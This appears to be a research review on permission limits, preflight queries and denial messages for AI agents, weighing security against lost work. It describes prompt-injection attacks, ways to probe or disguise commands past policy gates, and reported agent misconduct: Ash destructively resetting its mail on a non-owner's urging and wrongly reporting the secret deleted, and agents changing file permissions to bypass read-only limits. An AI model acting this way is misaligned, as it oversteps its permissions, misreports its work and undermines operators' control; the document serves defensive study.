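The strictest level changes the network, files and privileges together, so Boundary-Bench can't isolate the allowlist's effect on success. Most of the drop in success appears earlier, when the agents lose only root access. Averaged over the 12 pairs and all 89 tasks, success falls from 73.7 percent in the control to 61.4 percent at the non-root level and 59.4 percent at the strictest level. Four pairs, including Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better at the strictest level than at the non-root one, though the differences could be due to chance.

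The seven impossible tasks account for roughly 6 of the 12 points in the first drop. The researchers' totals imply that the average pair completed about six of these tasks as root but fewer than one as an ordinary user. Terminal-Bench was written for agents with full control of the machine, but many agents already work under ordinary user accounts and have no root access to lose.

The allowlist alone may lower scores by more than two points, because the researchers added it after removing root access, when many tasks had already failed. If they had restricted the network first, some of the same failures would have counted against the network restriction. Costs followed a different pattern from scores. Grok's bill rose by about $35 when it lost root access and by another $42 at the strictest level.

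According to their notes on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the network limit alone broke the reference solution in 6, the limits on files and privileges alone broke it in 15, and both kinds contributed in 11. So the network limit contributed to about half of these failures, but was seldom the only cause.

The list also rarely made a task impossible. The researchers added no domains for particular tasks, and the list lacked 21 of the 30 domains that the reference solutions use. Even so, the network restrictions alone made only the Hugging Face task impossible, because the missing files usually had copies on a permitted site. For one of the blocked Hugging Face models, the researchers found identical files on Amazon's storage service, which the list permits as a whole. But such a broad entry creates the risk of data leaks that GitLab warns about. A shorter list would be safer, though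 agents would probably complete less work with it. Boundary-Bench measures only the work, so operators can't use it to judge whether the protection justified the lost work.

### A limit on one kind of action

All of Boundary-Bench's limits apply to everything the agent runs, but a narrower limit can leave most of the work unaffected. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. The bank requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before it changes any records.

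The researchers compared three versions of an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The version with no enforced limits completed 46.2 percent of the tasks and changed something before verification in 4.3 percent of them.

Another version divided each conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. Code decided which phase the agent was in and let it use only the tools for that phase. This version's score fell to 0.200. It also failed to enforce the rule, because the code sometimes got the phase wrong and let a change through too early in 4.4 percent of tasks, about as often as with no limits.

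In the last version, the agent had all its tools at all times, with a single gate. If it tried to change a record before successfully verifying the customer, the software held back the call and prompted it to verify first. None of the agent's 467 changes came before verification, and this version scored 0.490.

The slightly higher score with the gate, 47 of 96 tasks completed against 43 of 93 without limits, isn't evidence that the gate helped. Each task ran only once, and when the researchers repeated some other runs with the same model, the totals moved by about three tasks. But the drop to 0.200 is far too large to be due to chance.

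The phase version also differed in other ways, including a task queue and limits on retries, so the tool restrictions may not explain the whole drop. Still, the comparison is a good reason to put the check on the action itself, because the software can check directly whether a call would change a record and whether verification has succeeded. To restrict tools by phase, it has to infer which phase a conversation is in, and each wrong inference removes tools that the agent needs.

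However, the gate raised the average cost per task from $0.0091 to $0.0224, a 146 percent increase that is close to Grok's in Boundary-Bench. Lim and colleagues explain that verification made some conversations longer. The increase seems large for a rule that the unrestricted agent broke in only four tasks, so it may have another cause as well.

The small number of violations also made this an easy test. In the same study, an unrestricted agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 made changes too early in 41.7 percent of tasks. A gate would interrupt that agent much more often, but the researchers didn't test the gate on it. The gate also doesn't check whether a change is correct. The unrestricted DeepSeek agent got the details wrong in more than a quarter of its changes, and an agent can still cancel the wrong card after verifying the customer.

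The contrast with Boundary-Bench is only suggestive, because the tasks differed so much. The agent also received instructions from the gate on what to do next, while Boundary-Bench's agents received only errors.

### When the job needs what the limit blocks

A narrow limit can still greatly reduce how much work an agent completes if it blocks something the job depends on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents with one security setting on and off, keeping the other settings fixed. Boundary-Bench has no such comparison of network limits. All the agents used GLM-5.2. The researchers scored the share of checks that the finished work passed, so an agent could get partial credit for a task.

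One task was to repair a project's list of packages and install them from a package registry. Claude Code passed 96 percent of the checks over ten runs with network isolation off, and 76 percent with it on. In a typical restricted run, the agent repaired the code correctly and passed all four checks on how the code worked, but couldn't download the packages. A developer could finish the job by running the installation.

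Two tasks tested network isolation. Across both tasks and six harnesses, the share of checks passed fell from 90.9 percent without isolation to 66.4 percent with it. Of the 162 checks lost, 161 involved a network connection that the task required. The agents' local code did almost as well under isolation, passing 436 of 480 checks instead of 437.

But the researchers chose tasks that need the network, so the 24.5-point loss does not estimate the loss in ordinary coding. In Terminal-Bench, 36 of the 89 reference solutions use an outside domain. The same caution applies to the other settings, which Zhu and colleagues tested on different tasks. An allowlist of commands led to a loss of only 1.5 points, but the agents could do those tasks with the permitted commands. Read-only mode led to a loss of 34 points, mostly because the tasks required changes that the mode forbids.

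The tasks also contained planted attacks, which affected the scores for completed work. A blocklist of dangerous commands raised the share of checks passed by 5.2 points, partly because it stopped an attack from spoiling the agent's report. An operator shouldn't expect the same gain without attacks.

How a product applies a setting can matter more than the setting itself. When the researchers marked a project as untrusted, four harnesses ignored some of the project's files and still passed every check, but Gemini CLI refused to start and passed none. Having a separate model review approval requests, instead of approving them automatically, lowered Codex's score by less than one point and Qwen Code's by 44.6. An operator who switches products can't assume that the same policy will have the same effect on completed work.

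Permissions can also depend on the task. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attaches them to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, and software checks every action against that list and asks the user about sensitive actions. A skill for summarising documents, for example, needn't have the network access that a skill for publishing them requires.

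The agents' success rate on harmless tasks held steady in Gemini CLI and Claude Code and fell slightly in Codex. Token use, which largely determines the price of a run, rose by 24.7 percent on average. As part of each check, a second, smaller agent reads shell commands and works out which permissions they need. Pan and colleagues conclude from the errors that some of their permissions are still too coarse and that certain high-risk permissions need their own allowlists.

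### Estimating the cost before a rule takes effect

Before a rule takes effect, operators want to know whether it would block much legitimate work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a low-effort way to check. Its system uses a language model to turn a written company policy into rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call. Before anyone turns the rules on, the system tests them on recordings of an agent that worked without them.

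The procedure has four steps:

1. Record an unrestricted agent at work on a set of tasks.
2. Keep the runs that completed the task.
3. Apply the new rules to each recorded tool call, without running the call again.
4. For each rule and tool, count how many calls the rule would have refused.

If a rule refuses most of the calls that successful runs made to a tool, it probably blocks legitimate work. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9 percent of such calls. On another tool, the same condition refused none of the calls from successful runs and gave useful protection, so the developers could correct it for the first tool and leave it unchanged on the second.

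A rule can be right to refuse a call recorded in a successful run, because an agent can complete a task and break the policy on the way. In simulated airline service, 66.3 percent of the unrestricted agent's changes to records violated the policy, on the strictest reading of its confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues therefore flag a rule only when it refuses at least 90 percent of the recorded calls. This check would miss a rule that blocks half of all legitimate payments, so an operator should also look at individual refusals. A refusal rate is also weak evidence when it is based on few calls. Among the final rules for two customer-service tests, the highest rate was 83.3 percent, but for a tool with only six recorded calls.

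The system can catch some bad rules without a replay, by comparing them with the list of tools. For example, the model turned the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. That included the two tools the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past the rule. In the airline test, only 10 of 79 proposed rules passed all the checks.

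Rules that survive can still reduce the work an agent completes. On simulated banking tasks without attacks, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, although with only 16 tasks the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 21 points to a small gain. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The rules permitted payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before, and this account number appeared only in the bill. The payment was legitimate, so the refusal was a false denial. The rule can't simply exempt bills, because an attacker could send a fake one.

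In the airline test, the rules seem to have stopped few legitimate changes. Without them, the agent made 353 changes, of which 119 complied with the policy. With them, it made 116, of which 113 complied. These were separate runs, so the compliant changes may not be the same in both.

A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have found a permitted way to finish, in which case the count of refusals overstates the lost work. Or it might have spent an hour and several dollars on a workaround, as agents did in Boundary-Bench, and the replay would miss that time and money.

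An operator can instead test a sandbox by running a known solution under the new limits. Davidovich and colleagues found that this predicted well where the limits would lower agents' success. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked, agents' success hardly changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A company could do the same by running last month's builds and tests in the sandbox before it lets an agent work there. Any failures would show which domains and folders the agent will need, or which jobs to give to someone else.

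## Preflight checks and other ways to show an agent its limits

The agents in Boundary-Bench learned about a limit only when an operation failed. An agent that can check for limits in advance may drop an impossible step, choose a permitted route, or tell the user about the problem before doing much work. Rampart, a program that checks agents' tool calls against an operator's policy, offers a preflight query for this purpose.

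### How Rampart's preflight query works

Normally, the harness sends Rampart each tool call before running it. The request names the tool, the agent and the session, and includes the call's parameters, such as a shell command. Rampart compares the request with the policy and returns a decision. If the policy forbids the call, the harness gets error 403, and if a person has to decide, Rampart opens an approval request. The harness runs the tool itself, so the limit holds only if the harness acts on the decision.

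A preflight query contains the same request as the real one but goes to a different address. Rampart evaluates it and records it in the audit log, but doesn't open an approval request. Even when the answer is no, the response has the web's success code, 200, because the query itself worked.

The response gives one of five decisions. "Allow" and "watch" permit the call, and with "watch" Rampart also logs it for monitoring. "Deny" forbids it. "Ask" and "require_approval" mean the call can't go ahead without a person. The response also includes a short explanation and the names of the policies that matched.

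Rampart's examples involve coding agents, which ask whether they may run a project's tests or read a file of cloud credentials. The query would work the same way for email if the operator added an email tool and a policy for it. Suppose a user asks an agent to go through a year of late deliveries, write a report and email it to a supplier's subcontractor. Before opening any records, the agent sends a preflight query with the subcontractor's address and a provisional subject line. The query returns the decision "deny" and the explanation that the recipient isn't on the approved list.

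The agent then tells the user that it can write the report but can't send it to that address. The user could have the address added to the list or have the report sent to the supplier's order desk, which is already on it. The user chooses the order desk, and the agent writes the report for that reader. The agent shouldn't choose the order desk on its own and ask it to forward the report, because the operator may have left the subcontractor off the list to keep it from seeing such information.

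When the agent queries Rampart before writing the report, Rampart can check the recipient but not the text. If the policy also restricts what a message may contain, the agent has to query again with the finished message or send it and find out from the enforcement check whether it is allowed.

If the decision had been "require_approval", the agent would have known that a person must decide, but nobody would have received a request. The wait for approval would begin only when the agent made the real call, unless it asked the user directly. The sample code in Rampart's documentation keeps only a yes-or-no field from the response, so an agent using that code would treat "a person must approve this" as a refusal and look for an alternative.

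Yu and colleagues use "preflight" differently, to mean replaying old runs, which helps developers correct a rule before any agent works under it.

### Authorization of a call already made

"Pre-action authorization" is an enforcement check, not a preflight check, despite its name. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a version called the Open Agent Passport, in which a signed credential, the "passport", lists an agent's capabilities and limits, such as the domains it may contact and the amount it may spend. Each time the agent calls a tool, the framework pauses the call, compares it with the passport and the operator's policy, and runs the tool only if both permit it. The check refuses the call if the passport has expired or no policy covers the call. It took a median of 53 milliseconds.

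In the email example, this check would stop the message to the subcontractor and return a reason, but only after the agent had written the report.

Uchibeke, who works for the company behind the system, tested it in a contest with a $5,000 bounty. Attackers talked the agent past a permissive policy 74.6 percent of the time and failed in all 879 attempts against a restrictive one. The contest shows the value of a strict policy, but it didn't test whether the agent worked better when it knew the policy. The specification also lets the check refer a decision to a person, but the first implementation could only allow or refuse.

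An operator can use the same policy for the preflight check and the enforcement check. Only the enforcement check limits the agent's calls, so an agent that skips the preflight check risks only wasting work.

### What an agent needs to know to plan

An agent can often complete a task in several ways that require different permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from company records. It can process a few approved records on its own machine, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce a good enough report, but only the second requires permission to send records to another company.

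Zhou and Zhang write the goal as a condition on the plan. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and G is the set the agent currently has, the agent should look for a good enough plan with

A(π) ⊆ G,

which means that the agent already has every permission the plan needs. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission or propose a smaller result.

To apply this condition, the agent needs some knowledge of G. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that track where data came from and restrict its use. It points out that the planning model in such systems usually doesn't know the policies, which can lead to avoidable violations. The paper's system, Prudentia, puts the policies in the tool descriptions so that the agent can predict which calls would fail.

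A preflight query checks one call, so an agent planning ten external actions needs ten queries. Even if every query comes back positive, the plan as a whole may not be permitted. For example, if the budget covers either of two purchases but not both, the agent could get a yes for each, because a query doesn't use up any of the budget.

### Policy text in the prompt

Policy text in the prompt shows the agent many rules at once, including rules about matters that no query could settle, and lets it explain them to the user. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that puts an application's policies between special tags in the model's context and relies on the model's reasoning to apply them. The framework also uses software to check tool calls and file access against a declared list of permissions.

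The text uses tokens each time the harness sends it to the model, and the model has to work out how a general rule applies to a particular action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra apply such a rule. The prompt required explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models decided five times what to do with each of 150 requested operations, without carrying them out.

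Jing reports that the models permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations, counting a request for approval as permission on the assumption that an agent may approve its own request. The prompt required the models to ask for approval, so the figure greatly overstates how often they broke the rule. It is still a fair warning for operators whose systems have no person to answer the request.

DeepSeek's model requested confirmation in 62.7 percent of decisions about harmless operations, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 28 percent. The models also often gave inconsistent decisions. All five decisions on the same case agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. A preflight query that runs ordinary code would give the same answer every time under the same policy and show the agent which operations the operator considers dangerous.

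### Tool lists narrowed to the request

An operator can also tailor the list of tools to each request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a gateway that turns the user's request into a short-lived "intent certificate", which records the kinds of action and the data the request calls for. The gateway then hides every tool that doesn't fit the certificate.

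For example, a company may let its agent read and export records. When a user asks for a summary of this period's records, the gateway shows the agent the reading tool and hides the export tool. If a document the agent reads contains an instruction to export everything, the agent finds no export tool in its list. If it calls the tool by name anyway, the gateway blocks the call.

A shorter list of tools can't prevent misuse of the ones that remain, so the gateway also checks the details of each call. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects one of 2,350, and if the user asks to delete one named record, it rejects a call to delete another. Before a high-risk action such as deletion, the gateway works out what the call would do and ties the result to that exact call, so the agent can't reuse a result for one record on another.

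In 306 trials with synthetic tasks, the system never carried out an unsafe action, but it accepted unsafe proposals as drafts for later review at rates between 9 and 27 percent. A stricter version removed these drafts but blocked much more legitimate work. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main difficulty is deriving a precise certificate from a request.

The shorter list saves the agent from considering irrelevant tools, but it also removes information the user might want. Suppose the user reads the summary and asks whether the agent could also produce a spreadsheet. The agent can't see the export tool, so it may say it can't export records, even though the company allows exports on request. The harness could fix this by adding a short note, such as "Export is available on request", but an attacker would also learn this from the note.

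### Standard ways to ask about permissions

Rampart's query works only with Rampart. An agent that uses many services would benefit from a standard query that all of them support, and some standards nearly provide one.

The Kubernetes management system has a command, "kubectl auth can-i", that checks whether an account may perform an operation, such as deleting a program, without performing it. The command checks only the account's permissions, so another control, such as a quota, may still reject the real request. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines a common format that applications can use to check with a policy service whether someone may perform an action on a resource. Neither was designed specifically for language models, but a harness could use them to answer an agent's questions about what it may do.

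The standards for connecting agents to tools are less exact. According to Zhou and Zhang, the authorization rules of MCP and of Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, cover the caller's identity and its scopes, which are broad categories of access. Zhu and Wang found no standard way in the June 2025 version of MCP to authorize the intended effect of a single call.

Checking a scope can therefore give a misleading answer. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that permits sending any email. If the agent checks with the mail service whether it may write to Bob, the service finds a valid credential and returns yes, although the user never permitted a message to Bob. The answer is useful only if the service also has the restrictions on recipient and content, or if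 the agent instead queries the program that holds them.

### When asking first saves work

Whether a query is worthwhile depends on how much preparation a refusal would waste and how likely the refusal is. As an illustration, suppose that an agent needs 40,000 tokens (the units in which model use is measured) to prepare a report and 500 to ask whether it may send it. If p is the probability of refusal and the agent drops the task after a no, the expected costs are:

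- without asking: 40,000
- asking first: 500 + (1 − p) × 40,000

Asking first is more efficient when p × 40,000 is greater than 500, which means when p is greater than 1.25 percent. A query is therefore worth making even if the policy would refuse only one report in 70.

This assumes that a refusal wastes all the preparation, which is often too pessimistic. The subcontractor's report could go to the order desk with only some changes. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) found that 73.8 percent of an agent's recorded work in one safety test, and 58.3 percent in another, remained usable after software blocked a dangerous action. If a refusal wastes only the remaining 26 to 42 percent of the 40,000 tokens, the break-even probability rises to between 3 and 5 percent. The blocked actions in those tests usually came early, so the shares may be different for a task that ends with an email.

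If an agent asks about ten actions before it starts, it uses 5,000 tokens, which is worthwhile only if the chance that at least one answer prevents wasted preparation exceeds 12.5 percent. The agent should therefore ask mainly about actions that the whole task depends on, such as delivering the report, and about recipients or sites it hasn't used before. The policy check takes only 3 to 10 microseconds in Rampart's sample responses. Most of the overhead comes from the model writing the query and reading the answer. If the harness sends the query automatically when a task begins, the model only has to read the result.

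The calculation leaves out time and harm. A query may be worthwhile even when refusal is very unlikely, if the agent would otherwise do something irreversible first, such as announcing a delivery before booking it.

### An agent that found it couldn't delete an email

A limit can cause worse problems than wasted tokens. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, chat access and nearly unrestricted use of a shell, and invited twenty researchers to try to make the agents fail.

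A researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 that she didn't own, and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email, but nobody had set up a tool for deleting email. She kept pressing, and Ash looked for other ways to delete it, including resetting its whole email setup. When she asked for the reset, Ash first looked for further options and called the reset "nuclear", then asked twice for her approval, which she gave.

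Ash then wiped the email program's setup on its own machine, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the mail setup by hand.

If Ash had known from the start that it couldn't delete email, it could have warned the researcher before she sent the password. But Ash knew that the tool was missing when it chose the reset, so ignorance of the limit explains only part of what happened. Ash still had a shell, a person urging it on, and no suggestion of what to do instead. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have advised her to change the password.

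Ash also asked for confirmation, as a careful agent should, but from someone with no authority over the mailbox. A preflight query about the reset command could have returned "require_approval" and named the owner. An enforcement check with the same rule would have been safer, because it would have applied whether or not Ash made the query. This is a single case from a study designed to provoke failures, so it doesn't show how often agents react this way.

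### Helping an attacker find the gaps

Answers about a policy may also help an attacker. An injected instruction could have the agent ask about one address after another until it finds a permitted destination for stolen data. One of Rampart's samples tries three installation commands in turn and uses the first that the policy allows. An attacker could use the same loop to test different ways of writing a forbidden command.

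Preflight queries could help an attacker get past a weak check. Jing tested a gate that examined the text of commands. The gate let through 43.6 percent of dangerous commands that were disguised with tricks such as abbreviated file names. An attacker could use preflight queries to find out which disguises work before trying any of them.

However, an attacker can learn much of this from ordinary refusals, and hiding the query wouldn't fix the gate's weaknesses. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles include open design, the idea that protection shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how it works. The share of disguised commands that got through fell to 7.7 percent with structured requests, further checks and an operating-system sandbox.

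Some rules work just as well when everyone knows them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a client who asks a company's agent about an unreleased product. The software releases the information only if it finds a vice president's approval on record. A client who knows this rule still can't get the information by rephrasing the question.

An allowlist of recipients is more sensitive, because an entry may reveal a customer's name or point the attacker to a mailbox that someone else could read. The operator can reduce this risk by answering only questions about particular calls and limiting how many an agent may ask per hour. Rampart logs every query, so a long series of refused queries could also trigger an alarm.

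The operator should check what else the answer contains. After a refusal, Rampart may suggest commands that would allow the operation. These help a person who manages the policy, but an agent with a shell might try to run them. The harness can remove the suggestions before passing the answer to the model, and the operator should make sure the agent's account can't change the policy.

### Permitted actions that are still unwise

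An agent may also mistake permission for advice to go ahead. In one of Rampart's samples, the program checks whether the policy allows it to install "dangerous-package" and, if so, prints "Safe to proceed". But the check shows only that no rule forbids the installation.

When agents in the AI Village emailed Rob Pike, their rules didn't restrict whom they could write to, so a preflight check would have shown that the email was allowed.

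Fixed rules can't settle many such questions. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested software gates on agents' tool calls and concluded that they help only where the system's records are enough to decide whether a call breaks the rule.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the two questions apart, using a permission policy for high-risk actions and a separate model, the guard, that judges whether an action is risky in its context. In a simpler test, the researchers added only a guard to an agent. Across 1,024 tasks, many of which included an attack, the share with an unsafe outcome fell from 74.7 to 28.1 percent, and task success rose from 22.7 to 26.8 percent. A second judgment can thus prevent a lot of harm without blocking more useful work, though more than a quarter of the tasks still had an unsafe outcome.

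This objection is about how operators use the answer, and the query remains useful. It can help to word the answer as "the policy permits this message" instead of "safe to send". The agent or a guard still has to decide whether the message is a good idea.

### When the check and the enforcement disagree

A preflight answer can also be wrong. In Jing's system, a policy gate decides whether an action is acceptable, and a sandbox then applies its own limits when the action runs. The gate allowed writing to the workspace and the computer's temporary area, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. As a result, the sandbox refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1 percent), although the gate had denied none of them.

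This also changes the break-even calculation. A query to the gate would presumably have warned the agent about none of the six refusals, so asking first would have saved no tokens, even though the refusal rate of 11.1 percent is far above the break-even rate of 1.25 percent. At 500 tokens each, 54 queries would have used 27,000 tokens.

The opposite error, predicting a refusal that would not happen, also occurred. Before testing the real sandbox, Jing used a simplified model of it to predict what it would refuse. The model predicted 11 refusals among the 54 harmless tasks, but five of these tasks only read data, which the real sandbox permits. An agent that relied on this model for its preflight answers would have given up on those five tasks even though it could have done them. The model also treated deletions as blocked wherever writing was blocked. In one test, the real sandbox let an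 agent delete a file outside the workspace because the file was on a different drive.

The best remedy is to use the same code and policy for the query and for enforcement, as Rampart's matching request format makes possible. But this covers only Rampart's own decision, and a command it permits may still fail in a sandbox, at a network allowlist or at the service that receives it. Even a correct answer can go out of date before the agent acts. Operators can compare recorded preflight answers with what happened afterwards, and correct the policy where the two often differ. Preflight answers should also list the controls they cover, so that the agent doesn't treat a yes as a guarantee.

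These errors are a reason to run the enforcement check whatever the query returned. With that check in place, a mistaken yes wastes some of the agent's work but doesn't let a forbidden action through. A mistaken no is harder to notice, because the agent never tries the action and no refusal appears in the log. Occasionally testing actions that should be allowed would reveal this kind of error.

### Agents told and not told of the same limits

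These arguments make it plausible that agents work better when they know their limits, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have kept the enforced limits the same and changed only whether the agent knew them in advance.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest. They continued recordings of real coding sessions, with a model simulating the user and the computer for the agent being tested. The agent had to edit a file but got an error saying the file was read-only. Some agents got around the protection, for example by changing the file's permissions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it completely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it.

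The rule clearly made a difference for at least two of the three models. But a model simulated the file protection, so no real software enforced it. Lim and Neo also measured whether agents overstepped the limit, not whether agents that knew the rule finished more work or spent less on failed attempts.

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) bears more directly on completed work. Its system learns hidden rules of a workplace, such as side effects that a tool's response doesn't mention, and shows them to the agent. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the store of hidden rules reduced performance the most. But the store contains facts about how the workplace functions as well as limits, so this result doesn't show how much knowing the limits helps on its own.

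The same study also tested agents without the software that approves or blocks actions. They completed as many tasks as they had with it but broke the policy more often, even though they could still see the rules. This supports using disclosure and enforcement together, since enforcement reduced violations, apparently without reducing the number of tasks completed.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) varies what agents learn when software refuses a call, which is a different question from what they know beforehand.

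One more set of Boundary-Bench runs could supply the missing comparison. These runs would keep the strictest limits but list the 205 permitted domains and the writable folders in the prompt. Another set could offer a preflight query instead. The seven tasks with no permitted solution would be especially informative, because they would show whether an agent that knows the limits stops early and says why, or still spends money on workarounds.

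## What an agent is told when an action is refused

Some actions will be refused even if agents can check their limits in advance, because a preflight check may not cover every control. What an agent does next depends partly on the denial message. In Boundary-Bench, where agents received only bare system errors, many kept looking for another way until they ran out of time. *LEANGUARD* compares bare refusals with messages that name the broken rule and suggest a remedy.

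### LeanGuard's rules and hints

The program LeanGuard checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. In the LeanGuard paper's example, a shop's agent is exchanging an item for a customer when it reads a planted note and tries to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer.

LeanGuard first takes the facts it needs from the shop's own records, such as who owns the order. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so a note claiming that the customer has agreed changes nothing. LeanGuard then applies three kinds of rules. A permit (p) authorizes a type of action, a requirement (r) adds a condition, and a forbid (f) blocks the action outright. The decision is

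allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no errors,

which means that at least one permit and every relevant requirement must hold, no forbid may apply, and missing data leads to a refusal.

In the example, the requirement "retail.confirmation" fails because the customer hasn't confirmed this exact exchange. LeanGuard returns the names of the failed rules and a hint, "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent asks, the customer confirms, and LeanGuard allows the new call. A confirmation covers one specific action and works only once.

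The researchers proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof doesn't cover the wording of the hints or whether the rules match the company's written policy. The researchers translated that policy into Lean with a language model's help and corrected the translation by hand.

LeanGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five compact Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once without LeanGuard, once with LeanGuard giving bare refusals, and once with refusals that included the failed rules and a hint. At least 33 forbidden calls took effect without LeanGuard, and none did with it.

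### Fewer repeated calls, but few extra completed tasks

The hints reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 with bare refusals to 719. After a bare refusal, the agents repeated the same call and were refused again 30 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after a hint.

With hints, the agents also recovered more often, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Although most refused actions still never went through, recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5 to 9.1 percent of refused actions, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.02).

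Task success rose only from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Task success without LeanGuard was 72.7 percent. The gain amounts to 28 more completed tasks out of 1,390, but completed tasks that included a recovery rose by only ten, from 25 to 35. Most of the gain therefore came from tasks without a recovery, where the hints may have helped in some other way or the runs may have differed by chance.

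Four of the five models did better with hints, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent. It completed 43 tasks only when refusals came without hints, and 30 only when they came with hints. In 35 of those 43 tasks, no call was refused in the run with hints, so the hints can't explain the failure. The simulated customers' answers varied between runs, which can change the outcome of a task.

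Fewer wasted attempts may not lead to more completed tasks. An agent that tries an impossible action once instead of five times still fails, and a recovery may be only one step in a longer task. The hints led to more recoveries, but about three quarters of the tasks with a recovery ended in success whichever kind of message the agent received. Avoiding repeated calls can still save time and money.

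### Repairing a refused call automatically

LeanGuard also presents a search that corrects a refused call without using the model. It tries up to 32 changes to the call's arguments, in order of preference, and returns the first resulting call that it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70, the search could reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

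The search can help only when the problem is in the arguments, which was true of 252 of the 1,613 policy refusals. It found a permitted change for 88 of these, usually in about two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method.

The search ran on recorded refusals after the agents had finished, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had made the same repair itself after the refusal, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 in the other 66 cases. This is encouraging, but agents that find the right repair may also be better at the rest of the task.

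A permitted call may also not be what the customer wants. In one case, the agent requested payment of a phone bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search replaced that bill with an overdue one. It makes sense to suggest such a repair to the agent, and to ask the customer before changing which bill they pay or where their refund goes.

### Policies written for a single task

LeanGuard's developers could write 45 rules in advance because they knew what kinds of requests the agents would handle. Writing rules for a general-purpose assistant is much harder. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Sapien* of a tool for sending money. An agent needs it to refund someone who paid the user last week, but not to summarize the user's inbox. A fixed rule that forbids the tool blocks the refund, and one that permits it leaves the user's money open to theft while the agent summarizes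 the inbox.

Nobody is well placed to write a new policy for every request. The developer knows the tools but not what the user will ask for. The user would have to list the tools, recipients and folders the request needs, which could take longer than doing the job. The agent learns these details as it works, but by then it may have read an attacker's instructions.

Before the agent starts, Sapien has a language model write a policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Software then enforces the policy on every call. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and it can then pay only Acme, and only the amount on the invoice. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, Sapien writes the rest of the policy after the agent fetches the page, so anyone who can edit the page can influence that part.

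Sapien also shows the agent the policy before work begins. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent which argument failed which check and includes the check's code. It doesn't pass refusals to the user, because the user would then have to enforce the policy.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks such as office work and banking, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks. An allowlist of tools generated for each task ruled out 83 to 87 percent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the attacks used tools that the task needed. There, Sapien ruled out 64.6 percent of 212 attacks and the allowlist 32.4 percent. The search included an agent that could read the policy, so these results account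 for an attacker who knows the rules. Most of the remaining attacks relied on what a text said, such as false statements in a file that the agent was supposed to write.

Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within 4 percent of the unrestricted agent's. But writing the policy takes time, and the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, compared with 548 without it. On the Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both ways, it needed about a fifth fewer turns with Sapien, perhaps because the policy lays out the steps.

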